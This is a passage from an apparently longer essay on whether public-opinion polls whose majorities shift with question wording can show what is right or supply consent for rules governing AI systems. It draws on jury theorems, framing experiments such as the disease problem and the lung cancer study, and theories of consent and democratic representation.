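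For an odd number of people *n*, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If each person is right with probability 0.55, a majority of three is right 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84% and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. The errors of some people cancel out those of others, and a slight individual tendency towards the truth becomes near-certainty.

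A slight tendency towards error grows in the same way. If each person is right with probability 0.45, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 0.1%. A large poll is therefore strong evidence if *p* is above one half and misleading if it is below. Moral questions have no answer key, so we cannot check which is the case.

Dietrich and Spiekermann reply in *Jury Theorems* that systematic error is unstable, because people who realised they were usually wrong could improve by reversing all their judgements. This is convincing for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, but someone who is usually wrong about moral questions may never find out. *Does this democracy work?* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for states, since anyone who defends democracy with jury theorems needs a way to measure how reliable real democracies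 are.

### A wording that everyone reads

Independence can fail even if respondents never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes several common causes that make people's judgements similar, including shared evidence, a shared language and distractions such as heat. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but removes none of these causes. In most polls, the wording is also a common cause, because everyone answers the same question.

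Suppose a pollster tosses a coin to choose between two frames. Each respondent is right with probability 0.75 under the frame that helps people see the right answer, and 0.35 under the one that misleads them. On average, a respondent is right 55% of the time. But respondents' errors are correlated. If one respondent is right, the pollster probably used the helpful frame, and the chance that the next respondent is right rises to 62%.

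This correlation removes the advantage of a large sample. The majority of a 101-person sample is nearly always right under the helpful frame and nearly always wrong under the misleading one. Overall, it is right about half the time, less often than a single respondent, who is right 55% of the time.

### The revised theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, proved a version of the theorem that allows for common causes. It requires independence only among people in the same circumstances, which include the evidence they share and the frame they read. In the example, two people who both read the misleading frame are each right 35% of the time, and knowing one person's answer doesn't make the other's any easier to predict.

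Once the circumstances are fixed, however, it is no longer plausible that people are always competent, because some circumstances mislead nearly everyone. For example, an innocent defendant may look exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume a tendency to competence instead. This means that, for any positive *ε*, circumstances in which people are right with probability ½ + *ε* are at least as likely as circumstances in which they are right with probability ½ − *ε*.

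Under these conditions larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but certainty is out of reach unless no circumstances are misleading or neutral. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches

P(the circumstances favour the truth) + ½ × P(they favour neither answer).

Suppose the circumstances favour the truth on 70% of questions (*p* = 0.6), favour neither answer on 10% (*p* = 0.5) and mislead people on 20% (*p* = 0.4). The limit is then 75%. The table compares this case with the two earlier ones. Individuals are right 55% of the time in all three.

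| Number of people | Independent judgements | Circumstances that usually help | Helpful or misleading frame, by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 57% | 56% |
| 101 | 84% | 74% | 50% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 75% | 50% |

The coin-toss case does not meet the revised condition, because each person's probability of being right is 0.35 half the time but never 0.65. A larger group can therefore do worse than a smaller one.

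The revision also strengthens the case for discussion before a vote. In the revised theorem, any information that people share is part of their common circumstances, so discussion doesn't violate the independence condition and can make those circumstances more helpful. Under Condorcet's original conditions, discussion looks harmful because it makes people's judgements more alike.

The answer options are also part of the circumstances. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out that a choice between a road bridge and a footbridge can be recast as one between an exact design for a road bridge and any other bridge. If the exact design is the right answer, most people may reject it, because any very specific answer seems unlikely to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this is a problem only when one answer is much more specific than the other. A poll could easily create that problem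 by asking whether an AI system should respond in one precisely described way or in some other way.

### Two equivalent frames with opposite majorities

The two frames of the disease problem describe the same choice but produce opposite majorities. Suppose that one programme really is better. It is then better in both frames, so exactly one of the two majorities is right. If a pollster picks the frame by coin toss, the probability of a correct majority is

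½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

This is true whichever programme is better and however competent the respondents are. Interviewing a million people instead of a thousand would only make it more certain which answer each frame produces.

A majority for the programme with the certain outcome is no reason to become more confident in that programme if the frame would produce the majority whether or not the programme is better. This is also true when a campaigner picks the frame.

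Giving each frame to half the sample and pooling the answers would not reliably show which programme most people favour apart from the framing. With the original figures, pooled support for the certain programme would be 47%. If the two frames shifted answers equally in opposite directions, their effects would roughly cancel, and this figure would reflect people's views apart from the frame. But nobody knows whether the shifts are equal, and with a result this close, a small difference between them would be enough to change which programme has the majority.

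The calculation also assumes that one programme is better. Both save 200 people on average, so they might be equally good. In that case neither majority made a mistake by picking one of them, but anyone who judged one programme better was wrong in either frame.

### From framing to unreliability

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Demaree-Cotton sets out his 2008 argument in five steps, which come to this:

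1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know it, the intuitions are not justified unless an inference confirms them.
2. If framing affects moral intuitions, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified unless an inference confirms them.

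The conclusion is milder than scepticism about morality, because it allows people to be justified in a moral belief if they can support it with an argument. But it matters for polls, which usually collect verdicts without asking for arguments.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument. The premise resembles the everyday rule that someone who knows a thermometer is often wrong should check its reading before relying on it.

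The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Hearing a trolley case in a Scottish accent cannot change whether it is wrong to turn the trolley, and if "kill" and "save" describe the same act, the choice of word can't either. Someone who would call the act wrong under one description and not wrong under the other must be mistaken in one of those judgments. We can tell this without knowing the right answer, which we usually need in order to find an error.

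The experiments support the third premise, though more for some questions than for others. The order of the cases changed judgements about diverting a trolley far more than judgements about pushing a man off a bridge. Pollsters, who have known about wording effects for decades, can easily accept the fourth premise.

Hermann (2017), in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*, examines a later version of the argument, published in 2011, that covers every moral belief. This version cites studies of emotion and partiality, as well as framing, as evidence that moral beliefs are often false. Sinnott-Armstrong compares a moral belief to a glass of wine bought in California, and supposes that 60% of the wine sold there is local. A buyer who knows nothing else should put the chance that the glass is local at 60%. The buyer should change that estimate on learning that the glass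 came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, but not because of a vague impression from the taste, unless the buyer is an expert. Similarly, he argues that people should think any particular moral belief quite likely to be false unless they have evidence that it belongs to a more reliable class. Using such evidence requires an inference, so he concludes that no informed adult is justified in a moral belief without an inference to support it.

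Hermann objects that people do not normally use general statistics to work out how likely their own moral beliefs are to be true. It would be odd to do this with the belief that killing an innocent person for fun is wrong, because that belief is not open to reasonable doubt. Hermann adds that the studies show at most what can interfere with true moral beliefs, not that a large share of moral beliefs are false.

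These objections are good when applied to a person reflecting on a firm conviction. They are weaker when applied to a norm-setter reading a poll, who is in the wine buyer's position, with a result, some general knowledge of how often such results depend on wording, and perhaps nothing else. A split ballot would provide the kind of extra evidence Sinnott-Armstrong has in mind.

### If most judgements stay the same

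Demaree-Cotton replies that framing effects alone do not make intuitions unreliable, because no source of belief is perfect. On this view, the second premise should apply only to intuitions that a frame is sufficiently likely to determine. Demaree-Cotton thinks the premise does not apply to most intuitions, given the disputed estimate that about 80% of judgements would stay the same if the framing changed. Joshua May defended moral judgement on similar grounds.

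Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, cautions that consistency is not the same as reliability, since a person can give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a share *s* of people would change their answer between two equivalent frames. Each of them is right in exactly one frame. If a share *g* of the others are right, average reliability across the two frames is

*s*/2 + (1 − *s*) × *g*.

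When *s* is 20%, the error rate can be anything from 10% to 90%, depending on *g*. The experiments measure *s* but not *g*, so they show only that the error rate is at least 10%. As Andow notes, framing effects alone cannot prove that intuitions are right less than half the time. Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief is not justified if its chance of error is as high as 45%. For framing alone to cause that much error, 90% of people would have to change their answers.

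If *s* is about 20%, the reply works fairly well for individuals but not for majorities, because moving 20% of people can turn 60% support into 40%. Across the two frames, framing alone then makes individuals wrong only 10% of the time, but the majority is right in only one of the frames. Demaree-Cotton points out that the 20% could be the same people every time or different people on different questions. A close poll can reverse in either case.

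How much unreliability is acceptable also depends on the stakes. McDonald and colleagues argue that an error rate tolerable in a harmless case may be too high when mistakes could break up families or societies. On that view, a majority opinion reliable enough to settle the tone of an AI system's jokes may not be reliable enough to decide when the system should withhold medical information.

### If the frames carry different information

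In 2006 the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that logically equivalent frames can still tell people different things, because speakers have reasons for the words they choose. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty, so a listener can learn something about the glass's past from the phrase. Likewise, a doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, instead of saying that 10% die, may be hinting that the operation is a good idea, and a patient who responds to the hint is being reasonable.

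If this happens in moral surveys, respondents who change their answers may not be inconsistent, and the second premise fails for them. McDonald and colleagues reply that the explanation needs checking case by case, and that changes in answers between truly equivalent frames would still reveal unreliability.

In a framing experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it contains no real advice about which programme is better. Respondents who take it as a recommendation are reasoning sensibly from a false clue, and everyone given the same wording receives the same clue. This is a misleading circumstance in the revised jury theorem's sense. The reply therefore defends the respondents' rationality but does not make a poll majority better evidence of what is right.

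The reply is stronger where one frame openly adds facts, as in the Norwegian questions on chronic illness. A majority for the narrower policy and a majority against the wider one could both be right, so the coin-toss argument doesn't apply here.

### If one frame gives a better view

A judgement made in good conditions does not become doubtful just because people judge differently in bad ones. A stick half under water looks bent, but this is no reason to distrust how it looks on dry land. Similarly, one frame may be better than another for making moral judgements. For example, describing outcomes in terms of deaths might make people take the victims seriously, or it might frighten them into choosing a risky option.

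This reply is more plausible if people hold several stable intuitions that contradict one another, as a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests they may. A frame would then bring out one of these intuitions rather than change judgements at random. In a trolley case, "killing" might evoke the conviction that one should not kill, and "saving" the conviction that one should rescue as many people as possible. Both convictions could be lasting parts of a person's moral outlook, and one could be a better guide to the case than the other.

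To use this reply, however, someone needs a reason to prefer one frame, and that reason is an argument of the kind Sinnott-Armstrong says is necessary. If it makes the majority under that frame 80% likely to be right instead of 50%, the improvement comes from the argument, not from the number of respondents.

The reason for preferring one wording must also be independent of the answer it produces. If each side in the assisted-dying debate prefers the wording that favours its own answer, neither has shown that its wording brings people closer to the truth. Evidence that people understood the facts better with one wording would be more useful, because both sides could accept it before knowing which answer it favoured.

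### The strength of a judgement

Andow argues that even if framing never changed which side people took, it could still mislead by changing how strongly they felt. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), averages of 1.2 and 2.5 both indicate disagreement, but 1.2 indicates much stronger disagreement.

The strength of people's intuitions matters when those intuitions conflict. Andow imagines two people, John and Jane, who both think it wrong to claim benefits without legal entitlement and both think the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they are likely to design different benefits systems. Similarly, a norm-setter might find stable majorities for respecting users' choices and for preventing harm. If the norm-setter uses average ratings to choose between them, the wording of the two questions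 could decide the result.

One of Andow's examples comes from the trolley experiment by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel. Changing the order of the cases moved the average rating for opening a trapdoor from 3.24 to 2.12. This is a large effect, though both averages are below the midpoint of 3.5. The share who said the person should not open it also rose, from 52% to 80%. The change in the average therefore came at least partly from more people opposing opening it, so it doesn't measure only how strongly people held their views.

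Andow suggests that philosophers should stop giving weight to the strength of intuitions and rely only on their direction. Pollsters could do the same by counting how many people agree instead of averaging their ratings. But counting gives no guidance when two well-supported principles conflict.

### Majorities that hold across frames

The coin-toss argument does not apply to a majority that stays the same under equivalent frames. How much more we can trust it depends on how many other things could have misled people. In the earlier example, a large majority was right on 75 out of 100 questions. Suppose that 20 of the 100 would reverse under an equivalent frame. If a coin toss picks the frame, the majority is right on about 10 of those 20. That leaves about 65 correct majorities among the other 80 questions. Majorities that passed a wording check would therefore be right about 81% of the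 time, compared with 75% for all the majorities, and their remaining errors would have other causes.

Those causes can affect nearly everyone. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between white and Black people. A change of wording would probably not have reversed that majority, because raising approval to half the public would have taken an effect of about *d* = 1.75, well above the 1.2 of the original disease problem. By 2021, 94% approved. Few people would now defend the 1958 majority, although the change in opinion does not itself prove that it was wrong. If the majority had stayed the same under different wordings, that would have shown only that the prejudice did not depend on the wording.

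Surveying different kinds of people can help detect some errors that changing the wording cannot. People with different backgrounds and sources of information are less likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is better evidence than equal agreement among people who share the same background and sources. It would still miss prejudices that all of them share.

### If there are no independent moral facts

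Jury theorems need a right answer that does not depend on the vote. This answer need not be a moral fact independent of all human attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a society constructs its moral standards, those standards can serve as the facts, provided they exist before the vote. A majority could then be right or wrong about what its society's standards require, and the question's framing could still mislead it.

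Dietrich and Spiekermann also consider the view that the right option is simply the one most people prefer. On this view, a majority can still be wrong if people are mistaken about their own preferences. This possibility assumes that they had preferences before anyone asked, which Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers puts in doubt.

If moral questions have no right answers of any kind, a majority cannot be evidence of what is right, whether or not it changes with the wording.

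## Whether a majority that changes with the wording can give consent

A majority that can't be relied on to be right might still be able to authorise a rule by consenting to it, because consent doesn't depend on good judgement. For example, a surgeon must accept a competent patient's refusal even if the operation would save the patient's life.

Consent usually requires that people know what someone is proposing, are free to refuse, and express their agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) describes how, during the 20th century, this standard replaced the trust that "doctor knows best". Philosophers call consent valid if it is enough to make the proposed act morally permissible.

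Consent can be valid even when the way a choice is presented influences it. Director (2024) points out in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that people agree to plans with friends more readily when they are happy. Nobody thinks a good mood cancels the agreement. Philosophers disagree about whether the influence of wording is similarly harmless, and their debate mostly concerns medicine.

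### Surgery or radiation

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) give the figures in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*.

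| Stage | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 alive, or 10 dead | 100 alive, or none dead |
| One year | 68 alive, or 32 dead | 77 alive, or 23 dead |
| Five years | 34 alive, or 66 dead | 22 alive, or 78 dead |

Eighteen percent of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explain that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero seems like a bigger gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

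Surgery kept its majority in both frames, with 82% choosing it when they read about survival and 56% in the other frame. But at least 26 in every 100 people would have changed their choice with the frame, including nearly a third of those who chose surgery when they read about survival. The choice was imaginary, so nobody was consenting to treatment. But doctors give real patients figures like these, and they have to choose some wording for them.

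### Whether the patient has agreed

Suppose a patient agrees to surgery after hearing the survival figures, but would have refused after hearing the mortality figures. The philosopher Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that her agreement does not settle whether the surgeon may operate. In the passages that Director quotes, Hanna starts from the idea that people consent to an act under a description, and that both descriptions of the surgery are morally relevant. Because the patient agrees under one description and would refuse under the other, there is as much reason to say that she has waived her right not to be operated on as to say that she has kept it.

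Hanna found it hard to believe that the permissibility of surgery could depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked". Asking what the patient would choose if wording had no effect on her does not solve the problem, because that choice would be hypothetical and consent has to be real. Since framing is common and unavoidable, Hanna tentatively questioned whether consent has the moral force people usually give it.

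On this view, the surgeon would have to decide on other grounds, such as the patient's health. That is hard to accept if the patient hears the mortality figures and refuses. Her refusal is as unstable as her agreement was, so by the same argument it seems to carry no weight either, yet few people would want a surgeon to operate on a competent adult who has just refused. Hanna could treat every unstable answer as a refusal, but would need a further reason to favour refusal over agreement.

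Director rejects the assumption that a trivial influence makes consent invalid. If a customer orders the salad, the waiter should bring it, even if the customer would have ordered steak had the waiter mentioned steak instead. This differs somewhat from the medical case, because the customer would learn about another dish, while a patient who hears the mortality figures learns nothing new. Director also gives a closer example, in which a sale still seems valid even though the furniture seller said that 90% of couches of that model last more than five years, knowing that "10% don't" would put the buyer off.

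Director concedes that wording should not affect a medical decision, but holds that competent adults keep the right to decide even when they decide irrationally. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, also argues that a tendency to reverse one's choice does not by itself invalidate consent. This is clearly the better view when a patient says no, but it is less satisfying when she says yes, because a surgeon who knows that she would refuse under the other description has some reason to check with her before operating.

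The fault may also lie with the doctor rather than the patient. If patients hear "90 live" as "at least 90 live", as David Mandel's work on the disease problem suggests they might, the two frames give them different information. A post on a BMJ blog concludes that choosing a frame to steer patients is then presumptively wrong, because it breaches the doctor's duty of proper disclosure. A patient misled in this way would not know what the doctor is proposing, which consent ordinarily requires, but the doctor could fix this by saying "exactly 90".

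### Treating framing like ignorance

Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, takes a position between Hanna's and Director's by comparing framing with ignorance. Someone who buys a bicycle without knowing the risk of serious injury has still validly consented, but someone who agrees to surgery without knowing its risks may not have. Chwang suggests this is because more is usually at stake in medicine and doctors know things that patients can't easily find out. Both reasons also apply to framing. A buyer who hears that 90% of riders are satisfied can therefore validly consent to buying a bicycle, even if they would have refused after hearing that 10% are dissatisfied, but a patient's consent to surgery needs protection from framing effects.

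Chwang considers several ways to present the odds neutrally. Giving both the survival and mortality figures may not be enough, because the patient might focus on whichever comes first. A pie chart avoids the words "survival" and "mortality", but the patient might pay more attention to the part coloured red. No presentation is neutral for everyone, so Chwang instead asks for agreement that the patient would still have given under any other frame.

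The lung cancer patient's doctor would explain that 90% survival and 10% mortality are the same thing, and that people often respond to them differently. The doctor might also ask her to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, which removed the framing effect in one experiment that Chwang cites. If she still wants surgery and the wording no longer matters to her, her consent is valid. If she now prefers radiation, she has avoided an operation she wanted only under one description.

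Director doubts that such explanations work, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study gives that doubt some support, since academics who already knew about framing effects were no less susceptible to them. Druckman's experiments are more encouraging, because the effect largely disappeared when people saw both descriptions of the same choice. A doctor therefore has good reason to give both descriptions, even if Chwang is right that this won't work for every patient.

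Some patients will remain susceptible to framing whatever the doctor does. Whether they can consent depends on the purpose of consent, which Chwang leaves open. If the purpose is to ensure that people make rational, autonomous decisions, these patients have not validly consented, but if it is to give people a fair chance to refuse, an honest attempt to explain the effect may be enough.

### From one patient to a majority

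A patient who agrees to surgery takes the risk herself, but a majority that agrees to a rule also imposes it on the people who said no. A norm-setter can tell those people that more of the public wanted the rule than opposed it. But if an equivalent wording of the question would have produced a majority against the rule, they can reply, with equally good evidence, that the public opposed it.

Director's defence of framing in medicine doesn't apply to a poll about when an AI system may report its users to the police. Director argues that since a doctor has to choose some frame, the doctor should choose the one that guides the patient towards her own good. But a rule about reporting users would help some people and harm others, so no wording could guide everyone towards their own good. A pollster who wanted to choose the wording that was best for the public overall would first have to decide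 which rule the public should have.

Chwang's two reasons for protecting patients also apply to polls about rules for AI. A rule for a widely used AI system can affect millions of people, and a pollster can test many wordings while each respondent sees only one. If Chwang's standard applies, only people who would agree to a rule under every equivalent wording have consented to it. They may be far fewer than those who agree in any single poll.

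Group percentages set only upper and lower limits on this share, as they do on the share who would change their answer.

| Choice | Support under the two frames | Would agree under both |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery for lung cancer | 82% and 56% | 38% to 56% |
| Certain programme in the disease problem | 72% and 22% | 0% to 22% |
| Not pushing the man in Footbridge, by order | 76% and 80% | 56% to 76% |

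A majority chose surgery under each wording, but as few as 38% of people might have chosen it under both. More than half the public is certain to agree under both wordings only if the percentages who agree in the two polls add up to more than 150.

This standard is so strict that ordinary elections do not meet it, since nobody asks voters whether they would vote the same way on a differently worded ballot. However, an election relies not only on each voter's support for the winning option but also on people having accepted the election as a way of settling disagreements.

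### Choosing the words and choosing the agenda

A pollster who can produce a majority for either side by changing the wording has, in effect, chosen the outcome. The political scientist William Riker made a similar argument about people who control which options come to a vote and in what order. In a hypothetical case, a third of the public holds each of these rankings of three rules for allocating a scarce kidney.

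| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Youngest patient | Sickest patient | Longest wait |
| One third | Sickest patient | Longest wait | Youngest patient |
| One third | Longest wait | Youngest patient | Sickest patient |

Two thirds of voters prefer the youngest patient to the sickest, two thirds prefer the sickest to the one who has waited longest, and two thirds prefer the one who has waited longest to the youngest. If they vote on two of these rules and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three by saving it for last, even though every voter has a consistent view. Riker concluded that an election result cannot be read as the will of the people. He described what remained of popular rule as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular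 veto" on what political leaders do (quoted in Bartels, 2003, *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*).

Framing is in one way more damaging than control of the agenda, because it can reverse a vote between just two options, and there may be no stable ranking behind either result. The order of votes makes no difference if one option would beat each of the others and people vote for what they prefer. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, for example, mandatory standards beat both a ban and no regulation, so they would have won in any order. But with rankings like those above, an agenda-setter can get any result, while a pollster can reverse only the majorities that respond to wording.

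Bartels describes a real vote, Houston's 1997 referendum on affirmative action, in which the wording may have decided the result. Campaigners wanted to ask voters whether to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment", wording that Californians had approved a year earlier and that polls suggested Houston would approve too. The city council instead asked whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, and voters said no by 55% to 45%. According to the newspaper report that Bartels quotes, the legal effect was the same under either wording.

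With that margin, the council's wording could have changed the outcome by moving just over 5% of voters. Nobody knows whether it did, because the original question never went to a vote, and the campaign may have changed minds after the polls. But the losing side challenged the wording in court, and a larger turnout would not have resolved that complaint.

### Whether there is a preference to respect

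Riker's argument allows each voter a definite ranking of policies. Bartels goes further and argues that people have attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable reactions to parts of an issue, but not preferences, which would require a complete and consistent ranking of policies. If Bartels is right, a norm-setter cannot find a wording that reveals what the public really wants, because there are no underlying preferences for a poll to discover.

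Even opinion on abortion, which Americans have debated for decades, seems to fit this description. In a 1996 survey, about 40% said the law should always let a woman obtain an abortion as a matter of personal choice. A year later, 39% of that group supported banning certain late-term abortions, 49% opposed a ban and 12% were undecided. Some may have changed their minds, but many had probably not thought of late-term abortions when they agreed to "always". Agreement to a general rule may therefore not cover applications that its supporters would reject.

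In three 1970s experiments that Bartels also cites, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. Bartels sees no sensible way to tell which figure is the public's true opinion, but neither wording produced a majority for stopping the speech. Norwegians similarly gave low average ratings to assisted dying for people who are merely tired of life, whichever wording and order they saw. People whose opinions shift with the wording can still reliably reject some proposals, so something like Riker's veto remains possible.

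It is harder to say when the public has positively chosen something. Bartels returns to the question about Communist reporters, where admitting them won majority support only when respondents had first considered American reporters in Russia. Bartels suspects that most observers would probably regard that result as more legitimate because it takes account of fairness between countries. But other considerations are also relevant, and a pollster cannot mention them all. Someone has to decide which ones people should have in mind, and the theory that governments should simply follow public preferences is no help in making that decision.

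### Opinion formed in open argument

If nobody can supply a neutral frame, people might at least hear competing ones. Druckman traces pessimism about citizens to two widespread assumptions: that people who respond to frames base their opinions on arbitrary information, and that elites often use framing to manipulate them. Both assumptions are more plausible when people hear only one side. Someone who opposes a Ku Klux Klan rally after hearing the cases for free speech and for public safety has responded to reasons, and no single speaker chose which reasons they heard.

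Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, questions the demand that public opinion exist before politicians try to shape it. Researchers expect democratic governments to respond to what citizens want, then find that what citizens want depends on context. Disch blames this "dilemma of democratic competence" on the researchers' expectations rather than on a defect in mass politics. Disch argues that political representation helps form the preferences it represents, and that its legitimacy depends on what Disch calls reflexivity. Roughly, this means that the political system lets people examine and challenge how others have presented an issue to them.

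These replies weaken Bartels' conclusion, because an opinion can be someone's own even if they did not hold it before the argument began. People form many of their firmest convictions in conversation with others. *Rethinking Citizen Competence* (2025) similarly argues that recent research undercuts common worries about citizens' abilities, and recommends improving political systems rather than trying to fix individuals.

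Competition between frames does not guarantee that the better argument wins. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested competing messages about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and found that framing effects depended heavily on the qualities of the frames. A frame can be persuasive without being fair, and one side may have more money or skill to find one that persuades. Houston's voters had a public debate before they voted, yet many observers still believed that the ballot wording had decided the result.

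The replies also give little support to an ordinary poll. Disch's standard applies to a whole political system over time, whereas a poll respondent hears no opposing side. The answers may reflect public argument if people have already debated the issue at length. But if the question is about a new behaviour of an AI system that few people have thought about, the pollster's wording may be the only framing respondents have encountered.

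### A rule, a procedure or silence

A norm-setter that appeals to consent could mean that people agreed to a particular rule, agreed to a procedure for choosing rules, or merely did not object.

A majority that changes with the wording is weakest as evidence that people agreed to the rule. If a majority approves the rule in one wording and rejects it in an equivalent one, the norm-setter cannot say that the public has agreed to it. The problem is smaller when the wordings describe different policies, as the Norwegian questions on chronic illness did. A majority for the narrower policy could support a rule of that scope, as long as nobody used it to justify the wider one.

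Agreement to a procedure is a stronger basis for consent. Two friends who agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin are bound by the result, even though it could have gone the other way. Similarly, people who have agreed to accept a vote on a fixed text cannot reject the result just because another text would have changed it. But it matters what they thought they were agreeing to. The friends know that the coin is random, whereas people who accept decisions by poll may believe that polls measure what the public wants. If nobody has told them how much the wording can matter, Chwang's comparison with ignorance applies to their agreement. The losing side in Houston went to court over who could write the question, which was an objection to the procedure as well as to the result.

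Support for a procedure can also depend on how someone describes it. "Letting the public decide" and "letting a survey company's questions decide" could describe the same arrangement, but the second would probably be less popular. Asking people to approve the procedure therefore raises the same framing problem, although they may find it easier to agree on a fair way of writing questions before they know which answer it will favour.

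The absence of objection is a weaker claim than consent, and changes in wording affect it differently. A norm-setter that claims only that few people object needs to check the wording that draws the most objections. The claim holds if 5% object under one wording and 8% under another, even if the share who actively approve changes with the wording, but it fails if 5% object under one and 55% under the other. Silence needs careful interpretation, because people may not know about the rule or may have no way to object to it. On Polis, the platform that Anthropic used for its public constitution, a participant who chose "pass" on a statement had neither agreed nor objected to it.

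## Ways for AI norm-setters to choose among wordings

If different wordings produce different majorities, a norm-setter can look for one fair wording, combine the answers from several, let other people choose the wording, or stop looking for a majority. Which option makes sense depends partly on whether it wants people's consent or evidence of what is right.

Combining answers makes sense only if the wordings describe the same choice. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, count something as a frame only if it has no bearing on which option people prefer. Choosing hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not a framing effect, because the season affects how good each one is. Similarly, averaging answers to the two Norwegian questions on chronic illness could produce a level of support for a policy that neither question described.

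Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest a test for whether a feature of a choice belongs to the option or to the frame. It belongs to the option if it would stay the same when a planner chose on the person's behalf. The test suits norm-setters because they also decide for other people. A car's colour is part of the option, since a red car is still red when someone else picks it, while the order in which a form lists the colours is part of the frame, since it affects only the person filling in the form. Bernheim and Rangel accept that some cases are unclear and that analysts will draw the line in different places.

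### A wording that both sides accept

The norm-setter can ask opposing sides to agree on a wording before anyone collects answers. Britain does something similar for referendums. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, to consider the wording of a proposed question and publish any views on whether it is intelligible. The Commission consults voters, plain-language experts, parties and campaigners.

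A question can be clear and still seem slanted. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, voters understood the question in the government's bill, but some campaigners and members of the public thought it was biased, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *EU referendum should not be yes/no question*. The Electoral Commission also tried making clear that Britain was already a member while keeping "yes" and "no" as the answers, but some people still perceived bias in every version it tested, as LSE's *The Electoral Commission’s advice to Parliament about the wording of any referendum* reports. The ballot instead asked voters whether to "remain a member" or "leave".

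If both sides agree on a wording, the losing side can't easily complain, as Houston's did, that its opponents chose the words. Agreement helps most with the consent claim, because people can accept the result of a procedure they agreed to. But the two sides may not know how the wording affects answers, and another wording they would also have called fair might have reversed the result. People on neither side have no say, so a developer and a privacy group could settle on a question about medical chatbots that patients would find misleading. Agreement also does little for the correctness claim, because an agreed wording is no more likely than another to lead people to the right answer.

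### Averaging the frames

A norm-setter that doesn't trust any single wording can randomly assign respondents to one of several and report the average result. Survey researchers often randomise question order for a similar reason, hoping to spread any bias evenly.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers problems modelled on the disease problem. 68% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 21% did when they read about deaths. Averaging the two wordings gives 44.5%, so the certain programme lacks a majority. With 475 respondents, the margin of error on the average is about 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why it is below half.

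It is less clear what the 44.5% measures, but it is not the share of philosophers who hold a particular view. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *The analysis of survey data with framing effects*, conclude that pooling answers this way "generally does not identify a useful parameter". People who follow whichever frame they see split equally between the options, which pulls the average towards 50%.

Averaging support across opposing wordings can leave a norm short of a required supermajority. If 75% of people with a steady view support a rule, but two fifths of the sample follow the frame and average 50% support across the wordings, overall support is 65% (0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 50), which falls short of a two-thirds requirement.

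A norm-setter also chooses how much weight to give each wording. It might give more weight to the wording people meet most often, but Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with this. There are several ways to count how common a type of presentation is, and anyone can invent more variations of it. A rare presentation may also be the one people understand best.

Nobody can tell whether framing effects cancel out when results are averaged across wordings. The average also does not show that people agreed to anything, since each person answered only one version of the question.

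### Requiring a majority in every frame

A more cautious norm-setter acts only if the same option wins a majority under every wording it tests. It would not act on the philosophers' answers, because 68% chose the certain programme in one frame and 79% chose the risky programme in the other.

Bernheim and Rangel propose a similar principle for judging what is good for one person. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if they never choose *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a planner should follow such choices and accept that other comparisons remain ambiguous. They prove that unambiguous choices never form a circle, such as *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*.

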